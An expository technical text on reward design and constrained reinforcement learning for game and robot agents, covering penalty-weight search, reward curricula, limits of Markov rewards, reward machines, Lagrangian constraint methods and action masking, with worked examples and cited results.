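Nobody has to try weights in a grid. Dierkes and colleagues used an automated method that gives many candidates a short training run and continues only with the promising ones. It can search for reward weights, for the algorithm's settings, or for both together. They applied it to several simulated tasks, including a humanoid robot that has to walk as far as possible and a robot arm that has to wipe dirt off a table. These are the median results with the SAC algorithm:

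| What the search could change | Humanoid (distance) | Wiping (dirt removed) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, default values | 3,273 | 101 |
| Reward weights only | 5,284 | 108 |
| Algorithm settings only | 4,881 | 132 |
| Both | 6,033 | 136 |

The wiping reward has seven weights, so a grid with seven values for each would take 823,543 training runs. The search used as much computation as 80 full runs, which took about 120 hours. In another test, the program searched only for the algorithm's settings and picked the reward weights at random, and the arm still scored 134 out of a possible 142. Good weights for wiping were evidently common, unlike in the Ubisoft arena.

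This is a good reason not to generalise from the 343 failures, but the two problems differ. In Dierkes and colleagues' tasks, a single number, such as distance or dirt removed, measures success, and the reward terms mostly help the agent succeed. The default weights also helped narrow the search, which covered values up to the next power of ten above each one.

Searching for penalty weights in a game with many constraints first requires a way to score trained policies. The simplest score for the navigation task would be 1 if the agent reliably reaches the goal within every limit and 0 otherwise. That score would have been 0 for all 343 combinations of weights, so it could not have guided a search. A graded score would have to weigh a missed goal against extra time in lava, which brings back part of the weighting problem. This part is easier, though, because the designer is judging finished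 policies and the score isn't used to train the agent. No program can score a soldier's style of movement, so a person would have to watch the agent from every run.

Another approach is to make each set of weights quicker to test. *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Disney Research for animated and robotic characters that imitate recorded motions. The reward has seven terms, covering features such as joint angles, velocity and smoothness. In each training episode, the program picks a random set of weights that add up to 1 and gives them to the policy as an input. The network that predicts future rewards estimates each term separately. A person can later change the weights and see the character's behaviour change at once, without retraining.

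This should help a game designer who can recognise the right balance but can't predict which weights produce it. The designer still has to find seven weights, and one set may not be enough. Alegre and colleagues point out that different motions can need different trade-offs, much as GT Sophy had different weights for each track. They also trained a second policy to adjust the weights from moment to moment.

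### Teaching the task before the rules

Even weights inside the workable range can fail early in training. With L = 2 and M = 0.5, the soldier earns 1 for the careful detour and 0 for standing still, so the detour is the best policy. But an untrained soldier that wanders collects penalties and almost never reaches the goal, so it can easily learn to stand still before it discovers that the detour earns more.

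A reward curriculum addresses this by training the agent on the task alone and adding the other terms later. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, using 15 simulated control tasks with an added penalty for large actions. At higher penalty weights, agents trained on the full reward from the start often learned to keep their actions small but did not learn the task, as happened with a robotic finger that was supposed to spin an object. Agents that practised the task first usually learned it, and then made their actions smaller.

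They also trained a mobile robot to reach a goal while keeping to a set speed, following a planned path and moving smoothly, using eight different weights for these requirements. The curriculum helped more as the weight increased. They left out a collision penalty because in early tests it had mainly discouraged exploration without improving the final policy. Sony's researchers had seen an extreme form of this problem when the racing agent pulled over to let everyone pass.

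A follow-up study, *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani, 2026), measured how far a curriculum widens the range of workable weights. The reward gives the task terms a weight of 1 − w and the terms for smooth, economical movement a weight of w. Training starts with w = 0 until progress on the task levels off, then w gradually increases to its target. On four robot-arm tasks with a target of 0.25, the success rate was 97.6% with the curriculum and 62.1% without it. With a target of 0.75, the success rate was near 0% for both methods.

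The timing of the switch made little difference as long as the first stage was long enough for the agent to learn the task. This is useful in practice because a schedule that needed careful tuning would only replace one set of numbers to tune with another.

However, these experiments do not test the situation that makes the navigation task hard. Both studies put all the behaviour terms into one group and give that group a single weight. The designer still has to balance the terms within the group, which is where the lava and marker penalties interfere with each other. The 2026 study also treats smoothness and energy use as things to improve as far as possible, with no limit to meet, so a high success rate does not show that an agent would satisfy a 99% requirement.

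Results with more stages are less encouraging. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning Based Log Loading Automation* (2025), a machine learned to grasp logs, lift them and release them over a truck bed. Adding the reward for unloading in a second stage raised the total reward, but introducing three groups of reward terms in successive stages lowered it. Freitag and colleagues cite a 2025 study of automated trucks by Pathare and colleagues, which also used three stages and found the curriculum largely ineffective. The two tasks differ, and another order or slower changes might have worked in either one.

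The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that abrupt changes to the reward can leave a policy suited to an intermediate version of it. It advises designers to track success, constraint violations and each reward term separately during training. The total return can rise because the soldier has stopped entering the lava, even if it has also stopped going to the goal.

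A curriculum changes the training that leads up to the final reward, but not which policy earns the most under it. With L = 5 and M = 0.5, the careful detour earns −2 and standing still earns 0, so a soldier that learned the detour in the first stage would earn more by standing still once the penalties reached full size. Something similar may have happened to the robot arms at a weight of 0.75, but Freitag and colleagues did not calculate the best policies, so the agents may instead have failed to find a better one.

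## Whether one reward function can express the task at all

Searching for penalty weights makes sense only if some set of weights produces the behaviour the designer wants. Reinforcement learning rests on a broader assumption of the same kind, the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward received over time. If that is right, every game task has a suitable reward function, and the designer only has to find it.

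### One number or several

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that abilities such as perception, language and planning can all arise from maximising one reward in a rich enough environment. Their argument needs a single number to represent a wide variety of goals. They say it can, because one reward can combine several objectives with weights, trade present reward against future reward, and express a taste or distaste for risk. If a goal is too fuzzy to define, a person can supply the reward by judging what the agent does.

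The program AlphaZero learned Go from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Earlier Go programmers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives. AlphaZero learned all of these together, along with how to balance attack and defence. Go is a less helpful example for games with many constraints, because its rules enforce every limit and only the result matters.

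In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept that a board game may have one clear objective but argue that most tasks have several that conflict. A weighted sum of these objectives cannot reach every trade-off between them. The researchers add that a single number cannot represent some preferences, such as a strict priority under which no gain in speed justifies any loss of safety.

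Silver and colleagues argued that maximising one reward is the general problem and that research on several objectives deals with special cases. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the single reward is the special case. It is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single rewards, but a method for single rewards may not handle lists.

The point about strict priority matters less in practice. A computer game has a finite number of deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state, so a large enough weight on safety picks the same best policy as a strict priority would. But that policy may be to stand still. The claim that a weighted sum misses some trade-offs is more serious, and three policies are enough to show it.

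### A policy that no penalty weight selects

Suppose a soldier can play a match in three ways. It earns reward for reaching objectives and incurs a cost of 1 each time it breaks a rule, and the cost may not exceed 4 per match. The designer subtracts a penalty weight *w* for each unit of cost:

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Total at *w* = 0.5 | Total at *w* = 1 | Total at *w* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
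| A, reckless | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| B, careful | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| C, idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B is the best single policy that stays within the limit, but no value of *w* gives it the highest total. It beats C only if *w* is below 0.75 and beats A only if *w* is above about 1.17, so a finer search would not help. When a search fails, as the grid search with three constraints did, the designer cannot tell from the failure alone whether the right weights lay between the values tried or did not exist.

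The reason is visible on a graph of reward against cost. The straight line from C to A passes through a reward of 4 at a cost of 4, and B lies below it, with a reward of 3 at the same cost. Any weight that makes A and C equally good therefore makes B worse than both, and any other weight puts B even further behind the better of the two. If B earned 5 instead of 3, it would lie above the line, and any weight between about 0.83 and 1.25 would make it the best option.

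The soldier can reach points on the line, on average, by choosing between A and C at random before each match. Playing A in 40% of matches and C in 60% earns an average of 4 at an average cost of 4. If the limit applies to the average, this mixture is allowed and beats B. But it breaks the limit in 40% of matches, with a cost of 10 each time. That may be fine for a limit on energy use, but it doesn't protect a player who meets the soldier in one of those matches.

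This qualifies Vamplew and colleagues' objection. If the agent may act at random and only averages count, mixtures of policies fill every gap below the line, and B is no longer the best policy. The objection still holds when the designer wants one consistent behaviour or cares about each match. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows that under constraints on averages, a random policy can earn more than any deterministic one, but concedes that it is often hard to get people to accept random behaviour because it raises questions of accountability and explanation.

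No weight makes the mixture the single best choice either. Below *w* = 1 the agent prefers A, and above 1 it prefers C. At exactly 1, A, C and every mixture of them total 0, so the agent has no reason to settle on 40%.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that translates easily to a game, with a guard that moves between a yard and two gates. From the yard the guard must go to one of the gates, and at a gate it can stay or return to the yard. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each gate and as much of the rest as possible in the yard. The designer gives a reward of 1 for each step in the yard and chooses a reward for each gate.

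If the rewards at both gates are less than 1, the guard spends half its time in the yard, which leaves too little time for the gates. If one gate's reward is greater than 1 and greater than the other gate's, the guard stays there forever. If both rewards are exactly 1, every policy receives the same reward. The guard could meet the requirement by choosing at random between its two available moves, but no choice of the two gate rewards makes that policy better than the rest.

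### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Although the weighted sum in the table fails to select B, a reward function without penalty weights can. If the designer already knew what B does in every state, a reward of 1 for each of B's actions and 0 for any other would make B the best policy in a match of fixed length.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask what such reward functions can express in general. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, that is, on the state, the action and perhaps the next state, and ignores anything earlier. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to an agent, Bob, through a reward. Alice can define the task in three ways:

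- She can name a set of acceptable policies. The reward must make them all equally good and every other policy worse.
- She can rank policies, perhaps calling some excellent, some tolerable and some unacceptable. The reward must give them returns in that order, though she may leave some pairs unranked.
- She can rank trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that make up a stretch of play. This lets her say, for example, that the agent should reach the goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, a nearer target within 20.

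For each kind of definition, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. In a game, a guard might pass two doors and have to search the left side at one and the right side at the other, in either order. Let the rewards for left and right be *a* and *b* at the first door, and *c* and *d* at the second:

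| Choices | Total reward | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| left, right | *a* + *d* | yes |
| right, left | *b* + *c* | yes |
| left, left | *a* + *c* | no |
| right, right | *b* + *d* | no |

The two wanted totals add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two unwanted ones, so no choice of numbers can make both unwanted totals lower than both wanted ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies *c* and *d* by the same factor. The right choice at the second door depends on the choice at the first, which a Markov reward ignores. The same problem arises if the designer wants a character to pick any direction and keep to it, but the state records only the character's position.

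Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting produced some sets that no reward function could express. The share that a reward function could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to what designers ask for, though, because a studio more often wants one good way of playing than several unrelated ones that must all be exactly equal.

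### An algorithm that designs the reward

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a Markov reward for a task or shows that none exists. For each policy, it uses the rules of the environment to calculate the expected discounted number of times the agent collects each reward. The rewards are then the only unknowns, and a requirement such as "this policy must earn more than that one" becomes a linear inequality. Linear programming finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the widest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no suitable reward exists.

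The number of possible comparisons could be enormous, since Hungry Thirsty, with 64 states and six actions, has about 6 × 10<sup>49</sup> deterministic policies. The algorithm compares each acceptable policy only with the policies that differ from it in a single state, and in that game each policy has 320 of these. This is enough because any worse policy can be turned into the best one by changing one state at a time, without any change making it worse. That series of changes has to enter the acceptable set from one of the compared policies, so if those are all worse, every policy further away is worse too.

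The running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This is fast for small environments, but a commercial game has too many states even to list. The result also requires that rewards can be any numbers. Abel and colleagues prove that if the designer may use only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

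### One reward for many maps

Games usually have many maps or levels, and a designer would like to use the same reward function on all of them. Abel and colleagues prove that this can be impossible even when a suitable reward function exists for each map.

The proof uses two environments with the same states and actions. The agent starts in one of two rooms at random, and an acceptable policy takes action 1 in the first room and action 2 in the second. In one environment, action 1 keeps the agent in its room and action 2 moves it to the other, so an acceptable policy always ends up in the first room. In the other environment, the effects are swapped, so the same policy ends up in the second room. If the reward depends only on which room the agent is in, the first environment requires a higher reward for the first room and the second requires the reverse.

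The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, though Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on actions. Their own example would not be one, because a designer could give a reward of 1 for the right action in each room. But the designer would then need to know the right action in every room in advance, which is what the agent is supposed to learn through training.

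A fixed penalty for lava shows how the problem could come up in practice. Suppose the soldier may spend at most 1% of its steps in lava, and the designer wants the highest reward within that limit:

| Map | Direct route | Detour around the lava | Wanted route | Lava weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 steps, 5 in lava | earns 1 less | detour | above 0.2 |
| Large | 600 steps, 5 in lava | earns 0.5 less | direct | below 0.1 |

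Five steps in lava break the rule on the small map but not on the large one. Each map has many weights that work, but no weight works on both. Tuning the reward on the small map would produce an agent that takes needless detours on the large one.

The designer can set different weights for each map, as the GT Sophy team did for its three tracks, or look for a better formula. Here, penalizing each percentage point of the route spent in lava, instead of each step, works on both maps with any penalty between 0.2 and 0.6. That formula might still fail on a third map.

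Given a finite list of maps with shared states and actions, the algorithm can combine the inequalities from all of them and find a common reward if there is one. Abel and colleagues conclude that a designer may need to know exactly which environment the agent will be in before designing the reward. A studio whose game generates new levels for each player doesn't know that.

### Giving the reward a memory

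A reward function can express most of these tasks if it can depend on what happened earlier. In the two-door example, the designer only has to add the guard's first choice to the state. The reward for searching the left side at the second door can then be 1 if the guard searched the right side at the first door, and 0 otherwise.

A reward machine is an organised way to do this. It is a small program with a few internal states of its own. Events in the game move it from one internal state to another, and each internal state has its own rule for giving reward. For the doors it needs only these:

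| Internal state | Event | Reward | Next internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | search left | 0 | Went left |
| Start | search right | 0 | Went right |
| Went left | search right | 1 | Finished |
| Went left | search left | 0 | Finished |
| Went right | search left | 1 | Finished |
| Went right | search right | 0 | Finished |

The agent must observe the machine's internal state as well as the game state. Otherwise the same action in the same game state would sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0, for no reason the agent could detect. When the agent observes both, the reward is Markov again and ordinary algorithms apply.

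With memory, the guard can also solve the problem at the gates without randomness. The guard repeats a six-step round of yard, first gate, first gate, yard, second gate, second gate, and so spends exactly a third of the time in each place. A machine with six states can reward each step of that round. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use a different kind of memory. They give the policy a running record of how far it has fallen behind on each requirement, and the policy switches its behaviour to catch up.

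For the three soldiers, the designer can count violations during the match and subtract a large amount, say 100, when the count passes 4. A then earns −90, B earns 3 and C earns 0, so B is the best policy, as it would be with any penalty above 7. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) applies this idea to several constraints by adding the accumulated cost of each to the state. It proves that the best policy meets the limits if the penalties are large enough.

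How large the penalty must be depends on how much risk the designer accepts. A fourth soldier that earns 5 and breaks the limit in only 1% of matches would average 4 with a penalty of 100, which beats B. The penalty has to exceed 200 before B is better. A policy with a smaller chance of breaking the limit would need an even larger penalty, which again risks teaching the agent to do nothing.

Adding memory to a reward function can make learning harder. Abel and colleagues warn that a reward that may depend on the entire history is a poor target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. A reward machine avoids this by storing only what the designer thinks is relevant. Even so, five counters that each run from 0 to 10 have 161,051 combinations, and the agent has to learn how to act across them. The designer also has to write code that detects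 each event, which is easy for entering lava but no easier than before for an unfair collision.

### The conditions for a single reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when the hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a list of possible histories with a probability for each. They then prove that a Markov reward exists for a goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

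| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle. |
| Independence | If the designer prefers one prospect to another, mixing each with the same third prospect in the same proportion does not change that. |
| Continuity | Given a good, a middling and a bad prospect, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one. |
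| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event. |

The first four conditions come from the theory of rational choice that von Neumann and Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Together they give every history a numerical value, and the reward for each event can then be the amount by which it raises that value. Calculating that reward may require remembering everything that has happened, unless the fifth condition also holds. With all five conditions, the discount factor can still vary from one event to another, whereas most designers use a single γ.

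The two-door example violates the fifth condition. If the agent has searched left, the designer prefers right at the next door, and vice versa. The earlier search reverses the designer's preference, and multiplying by a factor from 0 to 1 cannot do that. Bowling and colleagues describe a similar case in which the designer wants steady results. The agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If the designer dislikes variation enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. In both cases, adding the earlier event to the state solves the problem.

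A limit on an average is harder to fix because it violates independence and continuity. In the soldier example, with the limit on average cost, the designer prefers C to A because A exceeds the limit. Suppose each option is mixed with C, in proportions of 40% to 60%. Mixing C with itself gives C, with a reward of 0. Mixing A with C earns 4 within the limit, so the designer now prefers the mixture containing A, a reversal that independence rules out.

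Continuity fails because the limit is strict. The designer ranks the 40–60 mixture first, B second and A last. Continuity requires some gamble between the mixture and A to be exactly as good as B. But the mixture already uses the whole allowance, so adding any chance of A breaks the limit and makes the gamble worse than B.

One can read this as a flaw in the hypothesis or in the limit. Few designers think that an average of 4.00 violations is fine and 4.01 is unacceptable. If their real preference weakens gradually as violations increase, it may meet all five conditions, and the sharp limit is just a convenient way to state it. But some limits are sharp, such as a threshold that a game must meet to pass a certification test.

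Completeness and transitivity can also fail in a game studio. A designer may have no opinion on which of two odd ways of running looks more human, so the preferences are incomplete. When several people share the decision, their preferences can be intransitive, because a majority can prefer the first of three running styles to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No single reward function can reproduce these majority choices.

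### A reward that exists and a reward that a person can find

Even where the conditions hold, the theorem only guarantees that a suitable reward exists. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an observer may be able to describe everything a squirrel does as maximising one reward, survival, but that this description would not help anyone build a reward that makes a robot act like a squirrel. They expect designers to find it easier to write several rewards than one that captures every factor of interest.

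The design algorithm turns a complete statement of the task into a reward, but the statement has to list the acceptable policies, or rank policies or trajectories. A designer who could write a table of the right action in all 64 states of Hungry Thirsty could give it to the agent and skip the training. Nobody can write such a table for an infantry soldier. Bowling and colleagues also describe an efficient way to construct a reward from preferences, but someone must first be able to state preferences that meet the five conditions.

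People can fail to write a correct reward function even when a simple one exists. The Hungry Thirsty task requires no memory, randomness or limit on an average, and a correct reward takes one line, yet more than half of the participants in Booth and colleagues' study submitted an incorrect one.

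## Stating constraints separately from the reward

The rule that a soldier may spend at most 1% of its steps in lava is already exact. To put it in the reward, though, the designer has to turn it into a penalty weight, and nobody knows in advance which weight will produce 1%. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer specify the limit directly, and the training algorithm searches for the weight.

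### Limits instead of weights

A Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a task, consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and the reward function. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions, each with a threshold. Like the reward function, a cost function returns a number after each step, but the program adds up each cost separately.

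Let J<sub>R</sub>(π) be the expected return of a policy π, J<sub>k</sub>(π) its expected total for cost *k*, and d<sub>k</sub> the threshold for that cost. The task is to find the policy with the highest J<sub>R</sub>(π) among those that satisfy

J<sub>k</sub>(π) ≤ d<sub>k</sub> for every *k*.

When constraints are stated separately from the reward, a policy that breaks a limit is ruled out however much reward it earns, and a policy gets no credit for staying further inside a limit than it has to. Under a fixed penalty, enough reward can outweigh a violation, and a policy keeps getting credit for moving further inside the limit.

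### How the program finds the weights

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the common way to solve a CMDP, the Lagrangian method. It gives each constraint a Lagrange multiplier, λ<sub>k</sub> (lambda), which is a weight of zero or more, and combines the reward and the costs into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J<sub>R</sub>(π) − Σ<sub>k</sub> λ<sub>k</sub>(J<sub>k</sub>(π) − d<sub>k</sub>).

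We can see why this helps by imagining an opponent who looks at the policy and then picks the multipliers that make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds a limit, that limit's bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower L without bound by raising its multiplier. If the policy respects every limit, no bracket is positive, so the opponent can do no better than to set every multiplier to zero, which leaves L equal to J<sub>R</sub>(π). The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the feasible policy with the highest return.

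In practice, the program alternates between two steps. It first trains the policy for a while with the multipliers held fixed, using the reward

R − Σ<sub>k</sub> λ<sub>k</sub>C<sub>k</sub>,

where C<sub>k</sub> is the cost at the current step. This is the familiar weighted sum, so any ordinary learning algorithm will do. The program then measures how often the current policy breaks each rule and updates the multipliers:

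λ<sub>k</sub> ← max(0, λ<sub>k</sub> + β(J<sub>k</sub> − d<sub>k</sub>)),

where β (beta) sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose the lava limit is 1% of steps, β is 0.03 and the multiplier is currently 0.5. In the latest batch of 2,000 steps, the soldier spent 220 in lava, or 11%. The new multiplier is 0.5 + 0.03 × (0.11 − 0.01) = 0.503, so the penalty for each step in lava rises slightly. If the soldier keeps this up for 100 updates, the multiplier reaches 0.8. Once it avoids lava completely, each update lowers the multiplier by only 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003. Reversing the increase from one batch at 11% therefore takes ten batches without lava, so the soldier may stay overcautious long after it has learned to avoid lava.

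The method is guaranteed to reach the best policy only as the amount of data approaches infinity. Even then, the multiplier may settle at a value where several policies are equally good. In the example with the reckless, careful and idle soldiers, the multiplier would hover around 1 while the agent switched between reckless and idle play. On average, the agent's play would stay within the limit, but the last saved policy might not.

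### Thresholds that a designer can read

A designer can only choose a sensible threshold if the cost is on a meaningful scale. Roy and colleagues mention a 2020 study of simulated robots in which researchers first had to train unconstrained agents to find out what range of costs was normal.

Their solution is to set the cost to 1 at each step where the agent does a particular thing and 0 at every other step. The average cost is then the share of steps on which the agent does it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a limit of 1% of steps corresponds to a discounted total of about 0.1 over a long episode, but the designer never has to work this out because the program averages the costs over a batch of recent steps.

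A designer can require a behaviour by limiting the share of steps without it. For example, "look at the marker at least 90% of the time" becomes "look away at most 10% of the time". Every rule then penalises unwanted steps, so switching from forbidding a behaviour to requiring it doesn't turn a penalty into a bonus. Replacing a penalty with a bonus could change how long the agent tries to make the episode last.

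### Keeping one constraint from taking over

If the agent takes a long time to discover how to satisfy a constraint, the multiplier keeps growing. Eventually the penalties are so large that each update changes the policy drastically. Roy and colleagues prevent this by making all the weights add up to 1. Each constraint has an adjustable number z<sub>k</sub>, and its weight is

λ<sub>k</sub> = exp(z<sub>k</sub>) / (exp(a<sub>0</sub>) + Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>)),

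where a<sub>0</sub> is a fixed number that stands for the main task. The main reward gets whatever weight is left, λ<sub>0</sub>. With two constraints and all three numbers at 0, each weight is one third. If the number for lava rises to 3, lava gets a weight of 0.91 and the other two get 0.045 each. Lava now counts 20 times as much as the task, but the combined signal is no larger than before.

They tested this with a constraint that no agent could satisfy, never touching the ground. After 7.5 million steps, they replaced it with a feasible constraint for the last 2.5 million. Training remained stable with normalisation. Without it, the multiplier grew throughout the first phase, the network's predictions of future reward became very inaccurate, and performance collapsed.

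However, normalisation leaves almost no weight for the main task while the agent is breaking several rules. The third addition, the bootstrap constraint, addresses this by making success another requirement, such as reaching the goal in at least 99% of episodes. The weight of this requirement rises as long as the agent falls short. Whenever that weight exceeds λ<sub>0</sub>, the program applies it to the main reward too. The agent then gets stronger guidance from the dense reward for approaching the goal.

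### Five constraints at once

Roy and colleagues tried the method in the same arena as their grid search, with these limits:

| Behaviour | Limit |
|---|---|
| In lava | 1% of steps |
| Energy below the minimum | 1% of steps |
| Above the speed limit | 1% of steps |
| Looking away from the marker | 10% of steps |
| Off the ground | 40% of steps |

When they imposed one constraint at a time, agents learned to meet it and reach the goal within 3 million steps. They then imposed all five together and trained five agents for 10 million steps with each version of the method:

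| Version | Limits | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | all broken | learned very quickly |
| Five constraints | all met | not learned |
| Five constraints and a success constraint | all met | learned |
| Five constraints and a bootstrap constraint | all met | learned much faster |

The agents in the second row followed the rules in a trivial way and made no progress on navigation. Almost any attempt to do something more useful would have broken a rule, and the main reward carried so little weight that the agents had little incentive to try. The success constraint made doing nothing a violation too. The agents then learned to reach the goal while still breaking some of the rules, and later learned to stay within the limits.

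This is a large improvement on the grid search, which used about a billion steps on three constraints without producing a successful agent. The result also held with another learning algorithm, TD3.

The agents observed the time remaining in the episode and the share of steps so far on which they had broken each rule, so the policy had a record of how much of each allowance it had used. For the lava constraint, they also received 25 readings of the ground around them. A designer would need to provide similar information in another game, because an agent that cannot observe what a rule depends on may be unable to follow it, whatever the value of the rule's multiplier.

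A second test used a much larger map with mountains, tunnels, multi-storey buildings and 50 pads that throw the agent into the air. The agent had to meet four constraints, with the lava limit tightened to 0.1%, and it succeeded after up to 50 million steps. The success threshold was only 80%, so an agent could fail to arrive in one episode out of five and still count as feasible. The program updated the multipliers every 2,000 steps with a step size of 0.03 in the arena, and at every step with a step size of 0.00005 on the large map. The designer therefore no longer has to tune a weight for each constraint, but still has to tune how the weights change.

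### Leaving out the reward

The success constraint makes the main goal one requirement among others. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, go further and set the reward to zero, so that the agent maximises only its compliance with the constraints. They used the method to teach a robot with six telescopic legs to stand up from an arbitrary pose. The main constraints require each leg to be within 0.001 radians and one millimetre of its target position at the end of the episode. The robot can get there in any way that doesn't involve falling over.

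For comparison, Ishihara and colleagues wrote five ordinary reward functions, each combining a penalty for falling with a different reward for a good pose. None of the agents trained on these reached the upright pose, while an agent trained only on the pose and fall constraints did. The researchers do not claim that every reward function would fail, and more tuning might have made one of the five work.

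They then added further constraints one after another and measured the results, averaged over ten runs:

| Constraints | Pose score (higher is better) | Body touching the floor | Fastest leg joint (rad/s) | Final sideways tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and falling | 0.925 | 0.5% | 3.0 | 3.9° |
| + no floor contact | 0.920 | 0.1% | 8.9 | 6.9° |
| + joints below 2 rad/s | 0.901 | 1.0% | 1.1 | 3.8° |
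| + body level at the end | 0.896 | 0.6% | 1.7 | 0.06° |

Each new constraint improved the behavior it limited, but often made something else worse. When the robot had to keep its body off the floor, it swung its legs almost three times as fast, because nothing yet limited their speed. Limiting the speed then brought back the floor contact. With all the constraints in place, the body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time, although the limit was zero. The method balances the requirements without anyone choosing weights, but the requirements still conflict. With the final policy, the real robot nevertheless stood up from all 19 poses tested.

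The choice of learning algorithm still mattered, because a Lagrangian version of the common PPO algorithm failed to learn the task. Ishihara and colleagues also point out that constraints alone are poorly suited to goals without a natural stopping point, such as walking as fast as possible. A racing agent would still need a reward for speed, though a character that only has to behave acceptably might not need one.

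### Defining the task with tests

*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2026) starts from a similar idea, that people often want a result that is good enough on every count instead of the best possible on one. In this method, the designer writes two kinds of test, which both evaluate a whole stretch of play instead of a single step. Pass-fail tests define success, and indicative tests return a number, such as average speed, that helps the agent improve.

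The program compares pairs of recorded attempts by going down a list of criteria until one of them separates the two:

1. The attempt that passes more tests is better.
2. If they pass the same number, the program goes through the tests from hardest to easiest, judged by how rarely past attempts passed them. The first test that only one attempt passes decides.
3. If that doesn't separate them, the program compares the indicative measurements, starting with the one on which training has made least progress.

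Two attempts that both pass everything count as equal. The program trains a network to predict these comparisons, then spreads each attempt's predicted score over its steps. An ordinary learning algorithm then uses these per-step scores as its reward.

One of the experiments used a simulated two-legged walker that has to run. Its torso should be nearly upright (the cosine of its angle at least 0.9), at a height of more than 1.2, and moving at a speed of 8. The simulator's standard reward function is

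((3 × height + upright) / 4) × ((5 × speed + 1) / 6),

where each word stands for a score on that requirement. Agents trained on this formula kept their torsos upright but too low, even though height has three times the weight of uprightness. Agents trained with the tests met both requirements and ran just as fast.

Yu and colleagues found that the tests matched or outperformed the standard rewards across the tasks they report, using ten training runs for each. The agents improved more slowly at first, because the program had to learn the reward as well as the policy, and their behaviour was less steady from moment to moment. With PPO, the method fell well short of the standard reward on some tasks.

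The researchers built their tests from the measurements in the existing reward functions, so they did not have to work out what to measure. The method also has an implicit weighting, because it ranks attempts first by how many tests they pass. An attempt that passes two trivial tests ranks above one that passes a single vital test. Splitting a rule about posture into three tests makes posture more important, perhaps without the designer noticing.

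### Making forbidden actions unavailable

A Lagrangian method discourages violations but does not prevent them. A limit of 1% over a batch of 2,000 steps allows 20 steps in lava, and all 20 could fall within a single 200-step episode. If a rule has to hold every time, the designer can sometimes make the actions that would break it unavailable.

Action masking keeps constraints separate from the reward by changing how the policy picks an action. The network gives every possible action a score, and the program converts the scores into probabilities. With four equal scores, each action has a probability of 0.25. If the third action is against the rules, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the conversion. The probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient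 Algorithms*, proved that the standard way of improving a policy remains valid with masking.

They also compared masking with penalties in a small strategy game, where the agent earned reward for collecting resources. At each step, it had to choose a unit to command by naming a square on the map. Usually only two squares held a unit it could use, so a random choice was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map but only 0.35% of the time on the largest. The researchers tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for invalid actions:

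| Map | Best score with a penalty | Score with masking | Score after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the larger maps, the agents that received penalties mostly learned to avoid invalid actions but collected almost nothing. A penalty of 1 led to a score of 0 even on the smallest map. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) offers one explanation. When an agent learns that an action is invalid in one situation, the change to its network also makes that action less likely in situations it has not seen yet, where the action may be valid and useful.

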